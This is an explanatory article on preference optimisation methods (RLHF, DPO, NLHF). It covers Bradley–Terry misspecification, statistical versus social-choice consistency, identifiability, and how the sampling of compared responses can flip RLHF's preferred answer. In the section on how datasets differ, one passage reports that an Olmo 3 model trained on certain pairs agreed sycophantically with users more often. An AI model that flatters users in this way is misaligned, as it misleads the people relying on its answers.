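# Consistency and data sensitivity of preference optimisation methods as data grows

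## What do preference-optimisation methods learn from, and how?

Preference optimisation tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate demonstrations of good answers. The comparisons push the model towards answers that people or, increasingly, other models rate more highly. Developers use comparisons because they are easy to collect. Choosing the better of two answers takes less skill than writing an excellent one, and less calibration than giving each a mark.

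The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a scoring model to the judgements and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same result without a separate scoring model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't use scores. It is designed to find a language model whose responses are preferred, on average, at least half the time over those of any other model. All three can use the same set of judgements. Researchers disagree about what model each method produces when that set is very large, and about how much the result depends on which responses the judges saw and who the judges were.

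### Comparisons and the table behind them

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses as its running example a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. The models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record used for training consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It does not show how much better the annotator found GPT-4's answer, or whether the name or the caveat was the reason for the preference.

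For a prompt x and two responses y and z, the preference probability P(y≻z) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to z. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that most methods use no information about the annotators beyond these pairwise probabilities. Language models usually generate the responses that annotators compare, and the sampling distribution is the distribution from which developers draw these responses.

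*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Most of the responses came from the supervised fine-tuned model, and some came from versions already trained with RLHF. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, annotators would split about 84 to 16 on each, so the data contain a good deal of disagreement even when developers recruit and train annotators with care.

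Preference labels can also come from a model or a fixed rule. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect. In Tülu 3's preference data, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides Olmo 3's DPO data into three parts. In 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 models. Another 10,000 pairs were built from longer conversations. The other 125,000 pairs had no judge, and a response from Qwen3-32B counts as preferred over one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller.

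An example with a small population of annotators can be worked out by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. Each annotator ranks the responses and answers every comparison according to that ranking.

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 40% | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| 10% | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| 5% | B ≻ A ≻ C |

The annotators who put A above B are the 45% and the 10%, so P(A≻B) = 0.55. Adding the 5% who rank B first and C last gives P(A≻C) = 0.60. Everyone except the 10% prefers B to C, so P(B≻C) = 0.90. With the reversed comparisons filled in, the whole table of preference probabilities is:

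| Preferred over → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

A majority of annotators prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response by majority. Not every population has one, since majority preferences can form a cycle. A's majorities are narrow, though. 55% of annotators rank A first and 40% rank it last, whereas only 10% rank B last.

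### Turning comparisons into scores

RLHF and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a single number r and assumes that preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two such numbers:

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z)}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. When the gap is one, the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and when it is two, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each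 response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

In RLHF the scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the logistic loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

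where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and the average runs over the comparisons in the dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred response two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that comparison, and one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair, and that pair were the only one in the data, the loss would be smallest at a gap of 0.41, which is exactly the gap at which σ gives 0.60. So the loss pulls the scores towards the *share* of annotators on each side, and getting the order right is not enough.

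No scores can match all the shares for the three responses above. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along a chain. The odds of A over B are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the odds of B over C are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The odds of A over C would therefore have to be 11, which means P(A≻C) of about 0.92, but the actual share is 0.60, which gives odds of 1.5. In general, Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if each response y can be given a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y over z equal h(y)/h(z) for every pair in the data (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). A class of models is called misspecified when none of its members matches the true preference probabilities, as is the case for Bradley–Terry here.

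The misfit comes from pooling annotators who disagree. The 40% who dislike A most also prefer B to C, so they raise the table's entry for B over C while lowering A's entries, and a single scale cannot fit both effects. This happens even though each annotator follows a fixed ranking and the majorities also form a consistent ranking, with A beating both B and C, and B beating C.

The pooled table can violate Bradley–Terry even if each annotator individually obeys it. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses and the other half are indifferent among them. The pooled probability is 0.69 for each one-step comparison (top over middle, middle over bottom). Under Bradley–Terry, this would imply 0.83 for top over bottom, but the pooled figure is 0.74. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), who study such populations in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the scores that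 RLHF fits as the utilities of a "mythical user". That seems about right, because the fitted scores are the single set that best explains all the annotators' answers, and they may not resemble any one annotator's scores.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if the preferred response comes from one generator and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. The Qwen pairs in Olmo 3's data look very close to this setup, though later filtering could make the match less close. A reward model that fitted these pairs perfectly would have learned to tell a large model's writing from a small one's. That may well be useful, but it would not be evidence that anyone's preferences lie on a single scale.

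### From scores to a tuned model

A policy, written π, is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy. It is the sum over responses of $\pi(y)\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,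 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/τ), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if the reference policy gives one response 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rarer one scores a point higher, its probability rises to 40% with τ = 1, 65% with τ = 0.5, and over 99.9% with τ = 0.1. A one-point gap means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, so under a weak penalty (small τ) the policy almost always gives that response, even though 27% of annotators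 prefer the other. A weak penalty also magnifies small errors in the scores.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. RLHF instead approaches the solution step by step. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the scores to adjust the language model.

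DPO avoids this with a piece of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that the score stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves the policy and the data and nothing else:

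$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's logistic loss with the score replaced by τ (usually written β in the DPO literature) times the log-ratio of new to old probability. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training does not use a reward model or require the language model to generate responses.

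DPO optimises RLHF's objective written in different variables, so it inherits RLHF's assumptions, including Bradley–Terry. Gölz and colleagues therefore treat the two as one method in their analysis. The equivalence requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. It also concerns only the optimum, and two procedures with the same optimum can still behave quite differently during training.

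### Keeping the comparisons

NLHF starts by fitting a preference model instead of a reward model. A preference model takes two responses, y and z, and returns the probability that an annotator prefers y to z, whereas a reward model scores a single response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest starting with a language model prompted to say which of two answers it prefers, then training it further on human judgements with a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The only requirement on the model's structure is that P(y≻z) and P(z≻y) add up to one. It can therefore represent the table's values of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 together without changing any of them.

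Without scores there is nothing to maximise directly, since how well a response does depends on what it is up against. Munos and colleagues extend preference from responses to policies: P(π≻π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π wins against one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. In the example, a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time, set against a policy that always gives B, wins with probability ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.10, or 0.325. The objective is then

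$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For each candidate policy, the inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum then selects the candidate that does best against its strongest opponent. The Borda score instead measures a response against a fixed field of opponents, as the average probability that it is preferred to a response drawn from the sampling distribution.

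The objective defines a game in which two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always shows rock loses to paper, and the only equilibrium is for both players to mix the three moves evenly. In the preference game, any policy scores one half against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy guarantees one half, at least when the set of responses is finite, and both players choosing such a policy is an equilibrium. The NLHF solution is therefore a policy that no other policy beats on average. Voting theorists had studied the same object for decades as the "maximal lottery", where the lottery is the mixture over responses.

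In practice NLHF also carries a KL penalty, charged to both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reason for the penalty is much the same as in RLHF. A preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues also prove that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the game without it can have several when there are ties.

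### How datasets differ

Two teams could each collect a million comparisons for the same prompts and still have different data. The simplest reason is that they may compare different responses. Suppose both teams draw pairs from responses A, B and C, and discard pairs of identical responses. If one team draws the three responses equally often, each of the three possible pairs makes up a third of its dataset. If the other draws A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, then A against B and A against C each make up 43% of its dataset, and B against C only 14%. The two datasets differ in how often each pair appears, even though the preference table is the same for both.

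The two responses in a pair also need not be independent draws from one source. Pukdee and colleagues call the frequency with which each pair appears, however it arose, the comparison distribution, and developers often shape it on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that better response generators at first did not improve on the older preference data, probably because all the responses were now good and the pairs lacked contrast. Its developers then selected pairs with a wide gap in quality. Selecting pairs this way can also introduce other differences, including in length. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response is at least about 538 tokens (word fragments) longer.

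Some responses never reach the annotators. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values. They also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers covered a narrow part of the range of values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four candidates in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Even a million comparisons drawn from the ordinary sets would leave the preference table's entries for traditional responses almost blank.

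The same clustering produces near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to give a few substantive answers in many wordings, and that the number of wordings reflects sampling and filtering as much as what people want. Suppose C appears in three paraphrases alongside A and B. The five responses now form ten pairs. Three of these compare one paraphrase of C with another, and annotators presumably split about evenly on them. The comparison of A with B falls from one pair in three to one in ten, although users still have only three different answers to choose from.

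A change of annotators, by contrast, alters the entries of the table. If half of the annotators who rank B ≻ C ≻ A drop out of the example, P(A≻B) rises from 0.55 to 0.69 and P(A≻C) from 0.60 to 0.75, even though the responses and the sampling stay the same. In real data, the size of such shifts depends a lot on how much the annotators differ. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of a left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The loss is small, but these contractors were hired for the same job and worked under the same instructions. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

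Real datasets usually differ in more than one of these respects at once. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users more often after training only on the Qwen pairs than after training only on the GPT-judged pairs. The two halves of the data differ both in which responses they pair and in who, if anyone, judged them, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference was responsible.

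## What does it mean for such a method to be consistent?

In statistics, an estimator is a procedure that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. It is consistent if the guess almost certainly ends up as close to that quantity as anyone likes, given enough data. With $\hat\theta_n$ for the guess from n observations and $\theta^*$ for the target, this means

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta_n-\theta^*|>\varepsilon\big)\to 0 \quad \text{as } n\to\infty, \text{ for every } \varepsilon>0.$$

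If developers pick annotators at random from the public, the share who prefer y to z is a consistent estimator of the public's preference probability P(y≻z). If they pick at random from their own contractors instead, it is a consistent estimator of the contractors' probability, which may be quite different. So it makes little sense to ask whether RLHF or DPO is consistent without specifying the quantity being estimated.

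### Three targets

The least demanding target is the method's own population limit, whatever would minimise its loss given unlimited comparisons drawn in the same way. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO has exactly one such limit for any table of preference probabilities, as long as every response has some chance of being sampled and the policy can represent any distribution. That includes the table for A, B and C, which no set of scores fits. Reaching this limit means that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't show that the limit is any good.

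A harder target is the true reward, a single set of scores that produced the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a set of scores may not exist. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which sets out a programme for studying when learned rewards can be trusted, uses something like this target when it asks whether running RLHF forever would guarantee a good reward function and, if not, what errors might persist.

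Developers presumably want the policy that serves users best. Liu and colleagues point out that developers must decide what "best" means. It could mean the highest average utility, the utility of some subgroup, a personalised utility or a robust compromise, and sparse, conflicting comparisons may not be enough to identify all of these. Even the average, which is the simplest case, is difficult.

A method can reach its population limit and still miss both of the other targets. Suppose every user values response A one point above response B, but B is longer, and hurried annotators treat its length as a sign of quality worth 1.5 points. They behave as if B were half a point ahead and choose it 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to their labels converges to a half-point lead for B, which has the wrong sign, and a policy trained on that model moves towards the response that users like less.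 More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

More careful annotators would fix that example, but Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which even honest labels are not enough. In a numerical version, 19.9% of users give A a utility of 5 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80.1% give A 0 and every other response 0.5. Each user follows Bradley–Terry with their own utilities. The minority picks A over B 99.3% of the time and the majority picks B over A 62.2% of the time, so P(A≻B) is 0.50. The other responses also tie with one another, so equal scores for all responses match the table perfectly. Yet A's average utility is about 1.0, and that of every other response is 0.4.

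The cause is the shape of the logistic function. A utility gap of 5 is ten times a gap of 0.5, but it moves the preference probability only about four times as far from one half. The table would also be the same if B were the minority's favourite, so with one label per user, no method can do better than guess which response is best, however many users it samples. Several labels per user could help in principle, because the people who choose A over B would also tend to choose A over C. But RLHF, DPO and NLHF pool the labels and lose this information.

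Even a method that recovers the true reward may produce a model that usually gives the worse response. In the earlier example with τ = 1, the optimum gave the better of two responses only 40% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat such outcomes as failures of alignment and argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if RLHF's optimal policy favours the responses that people prefer. In this example, though, the two methods agree. Both end at 40% because their shared optimum stays close to a bad reference policy.

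*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) relates DPO's loss to how often tuning raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. This is a narrower measure than the quality of a model's answers, because both probabilities can fall while their ratio improves. For example, if tuning lowers the preferred response from 20% to 2% and the other from 10% to 0.5%, the ratio doubles, but the model now gives some different response 97.5% of the time.

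### Other properties called consistency

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, uses "consistent" differently. An aggregation rule takes a preference table and returns a winner or a distribution over responses. It is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Smith consistency extends the idea to tables without such a winner. These definitions treat the table as given and don't depend on sample size.

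Neither kind of consistency implies the other. Suppose a procedure estimates each response's Borda score against the other two and picks the response with the highest score. On the table for A, B and C, it converges to B, which scores 0.675 against 0.575 for A. The procedure is statistically consistent for the response with the highest Borda score, but it is not Condorcet-consistent, since A is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a team could apply a Condorcet-consistent rule to its first 200 labels and discard the rest. The rule would still be Condorcet-consistent, but the team's procedure would not be statistically consistent, because collecting more labels would not improve the result.

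*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines another property, win-rate consistency. The win rate is the chance that an annotator prefers the tuned model's response to a competitor's. An objective is win-rate consistent if its solution can reach the highest possible win rate as the strength τ of the regularisation, such as the KL penalty, goes to zero. The definition again takes the preference probabilities as given.

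Training a model to imitate the preferred responses fails this test. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and annotators compare pairs of its responses. Even with unlimited data, the imitating model gives A 37% of the time, B 41% and C 22%. Its win rate over the reference policy is 52.9%, whereas a model that always gave B would reach 61.7%.

DPO shares its optimum with RLHF under Bradley–Terry, so it does better on this count. But Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss during training need not mean a higher win rate, and they suggest choosing when to stop by measuring win rates directly. Theorems about optima also assume that training finds the optimum, and their experiments suggest it may not. They tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on labels from a judge model, so they had access to the true preference probabilities. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic,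 RLHF with a learned reward model and a penalty strength of 0.1 won 69% of comparisons with the starting model. A variant that used the judge's own probabilities had a better-specified target but won only 50%, apparently because training didn't get close to that target.

### When Bradley–Terry holds

In the favourable case one set of true scores exists, annotators answer independently, and Bradley–Terry gives the probability of each answer. Take two responses whose scores are one point apart, so that annotators prefer the better one with probability p = 0.731. If a share $\hat p$ of n annotators prefers it, the estimated gap is the logarithm of the observed odds, $\log\big(\hat p/(1-\hat p)\big)$. Its standard error, the typical size of the miss, is approximately

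$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.23. The better response could easily get anywhere from 69 to 77 votes, which would put the estimated gap between 0.80 and 1.21. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is a tenth as large, at 0.023.

Lopsided pairs are also less informative, because of the factor p(1−p). If the true gap is four points, annotators pick the better response 98% of the time, and measuring the gap takes about eleven times as many labels as measuring a one-point gap with the same absolute precision.

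With more than two responses, annotators needn't compare every pair. The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two that annotators have compared. It is connected if a path of lines joins every pair of points. Maximum likelihood fits the scores by minimising the logistic loss. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) recounts that, for a fixed set of responses, this recovers the true scores, up to a constant added to all of them, if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line keeps growing.

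Han and colleagues analyse the errors as if the graph were an electrical network. Each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1/(n p(1−p)), where n is the number of labels on the pair and p is the probability that one item is preferred to the other. The standard error of the score gap between any two items is approximately the square root of the total resistance between them. Suppose A scores one point higher than B, and B one point higher than C. With 100 labels on each of those pairs, the standard error for A against C is 0.32, even though no annotator has compared them directly. Another 100 labels comparing A with C add a parallel path and reduce the standard error to 0.22.

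A test of this on a realistic graph used the record of 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 players, with artificial results generated from known scores. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never played each other, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap between the two players' scores in 93.6% to 96.4% of the trials, close to the intended 95%.

DPO can recover scores in the same way. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a policy on preferences derived from known utilities, then reading the scores back from its log-ratios. The recovered scores were close to a linear function of the true utilities (R² = 0.97), apart from a constant that varied between problems.

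Convergence can still be slow when the number of responses grows along with the number of labels, as it does when developers keep generating new responses. One of Han and colleagues' simulations used nearly 800,000 comparisons of 16,384 items, with each item taking part in roughly 96. The true scores lay within a range of about three points, yet the worst-estimated gap was off by 2.31 points on average, down from 4.08 with 2,048 items and about 35,000 comparisons. These figures don't carry over directly to language models, because a reward model shares information between similar responses, but a consistent estimator can be this far from its limit even with a large dataset.

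### What the comparisons cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always imply different patterns in the data. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot determine its value. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and C with D, and prefer A to B and C to D with probability 0.731 each. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit perfectly, and so do scores of 1, 0, 101 and 100. Under the first set, annotators would split evenly between A and C, while under the second they would practically always choose C. Millions of labels on the same two pairs could not distinguish these sets of scores, but comparisons of B with C could, because they link the two pairs.

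Responses to different prompts are never connected in this way, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell from a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another which answer is better. This doesn't harm tuning, because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. The missing connection between prompts is also why the constant in the DPO experiment could vary between problems.

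A real reward model would score both A and C, but the difference between the scores would come from what the network has learned about other text. Liu and colleagues make this precise for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The labels carry information about a feature's weight only if that feature differs between the two responses in some pairs. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, we can't learn how much annotators care about length, however much data we collect.

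In DPO, a missing response leaves part of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, annotators compare only A with B, and A is one point better. With τ = 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever A is 2.72 times as likely as B. A policy with 58% on A, 22% on B and 20% on C satisfies this, and so does one with 7%, 3% and 90%. Which of them training produces depends on the starting point and the optimiser. (Whether the data include the responses that matter is the problem of coverage.)

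Unanimous labels cause a different kind of failure. If all 100 annotators prefer A to B, the logistic loss keeps falling as the estimated gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) builds on Lester Ford's 1957 condition for finite estimates to exist. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one from the other group at least once. A connected graph alone doesn't ensure this.

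With a true gap of one point, ten labels all agree about 4% of the time and a hundred almost never do, so the problem disappears in the favourable case where labels accumulate on each pair. But a pair with only one label is always unanimous, and for such a pair, taken alone, DPO's loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of τ. Early stopping and sharing parameters across prompts usually prevent this extreme result, but the finite gap then depends on those choices as well as on the label.

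### Sampling changes the speed but not the limit

Connectedness depends on which pairs appear at all. How often each pair appears matters less, at least when Bradley–Terry holds. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's population limit is then the same for every sampling distribution that gives all responses some probability. To see why, write μ for the sampling distribution and r for the scores, which in DPO are τ times the log-ratios. The loss with unlimited data is

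$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z}\mu(y)\,\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

For any pair y and z, the loss has one term for y being preferred to z and one for the reverse, and their sum is smallest when σ(r(y)−r(z)) equals P(y≻z). Under Bradley–Terry, the true scores achieve this for every pair. Changing μ changes how much each pair counts, but the true scores still minimise the sum for every pair. The same argument applies to RLHF's reward model, which minimises the same loss.

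The sampling distribution still affects precision. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the two teams from the earlier example, one sampling evenly and the other favouring A, collect 900 comparisons each. The balanced team has a standard error of 0.112 on both the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. The team that favours A has standard errors of 0.105 and 0.139, respectively. It needs about 54% more comparisons to measure the gap between B and C as precisely as the balanced team does, but both teams' estimates converge to the same scores.

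*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a simplified model in which frequent high-quality responses also speed up learning. They do this by strengthening the gradient, the signal that moves the policy at each step.

Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if DPO's limit is the same for every such sampling distribution, the preferences must follow Bradley–Terry. In the proof, they concentrate nearly all the sampling on one pair, which forces the fitted scores to match that pair's preference probability. If the scores never change with the sampling, they must match every pair's probability, which is what Bradley–Terry requires. The preferences in the original table for A, B and C don't follow Bradley–Terry, so two teams could ask the same annotators unlimited questions about the same three responses and still get different policies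 from DPO if they sampled the pairs differently.

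## Why does RLHF's answer depend on which responses were compared?

When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, no set of scores matches the whole preference table, so a reward model gets some pairs wrong however many comparisons it is trained on. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the resulting excess loss into two parts. One part arises when the model cannot distinguish certain responses, and it disappears if every response can have its own score. The other part comes from preferences that no scores can fit, so it remains even then. The sampling distribution determines how much each error adds to the loss. Errors on common pairs add more than errors on rare ones, so the best-fitting scores are most accurate on the common pairs. In the example of A, B and C, this weighting is enough to change which response comes first.

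### The fitted scores follow the Borda scores

Assume unlimited data, a free score for every response, and pairs whose two members developers draw independently from the sampling distribution μ. To find the minimum of the loss L(r) from the end of the previous section, differentiate it with respect to the score of one response, y. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and r(y) appears both in the terms where y wins and in those where it loses. Together they give

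$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \mu(y)\sum_{z}\mu(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

At the best-fitting scores r* this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big) = \sum_{z}\mu(z)\,P(y\succ z) = \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The left-hand side is the Borda score that the fitted scores predict for y. The fit therefore reproduces every response's Borda score exactly, even if it is wrong about every individual pair.

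Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r*(z)) over responses z drawn from μ. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), the fitted scores and the Borda scores rank responses in the same order.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the results. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the theorem to RLHF in 2024.

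For RLHF's ranking to match the Borda ranking, the best-fitting scores must be finite, which unanimous preferences can prevent. The model must also be able to set each response's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that no reward that is linear in fixed features can reproduce the Borda ranking in general.

RLHF and DPO therefore converge to a policy in which the response with the highest Borda score has the largest proportional increase in probability over the reference policy.

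### One population, two winners

In the example, 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If developers sample the three responses equally, the Borda scores are

- A: (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60)/3 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.90)/3 = 0.617
- C: (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.333

and RLHF ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Now suppose developers draw A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. A's Borda score becomes 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.5325, and B's becomes 0.5175. RLHF ranks A first. No annotator has changed their mind.

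Solving for the fitted scores shows where the errors went. With C's score set to zero, equal sampling gives 0.96 for A and 1.25 for B, and the second sampling gives 1.13 for A and 1.07 for B. These scores imply the following preference probabilities:

| Comparison | Annotators | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with C at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
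| B over C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With equal sampling, the fit is off by 12 percentage points on every pair. When C is rare, the error on A against B shrinks to 3 points and the errors on the pairs with C grow to 16. A weak KL penalty amplifies the difference between the two fits. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the policy from equal sampling gives B 95% of the time, while the policy from sampling C rarely gives A 65% of the time.

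Where does the switch happen? Subtract B's Borda score from A's for arbitrary sampling shares:

$$0.05\,\mu(A) + 0.05\,\mu(B) - 0.30\,\mu(C) = 0.05 - 0.35\,\mu(C)$$

A comes first only if C's share is below 1/7 (about 14%), regardless of how the remainder is split between A and B. So the choice between A and B depends entirely on how often annotators see C, which loses to both. B beats C by a much larger margin than A does, so each extra comparison with C favours B. Near-copies of C would also raise its share.

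B is not obviously the wrong choice, since far fewer annotators rank it last than rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptance over deep support, which protects minorities from responses they detest but can favour bland answers. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Borda chooses red, which nobody ranks last, over blue, the first choice of three out of five. Either colour is defensible, but it is harder to defend letting sampling decide between them. Here too, the result flips to blue once green's share of the sampled responses falls below a fifth.

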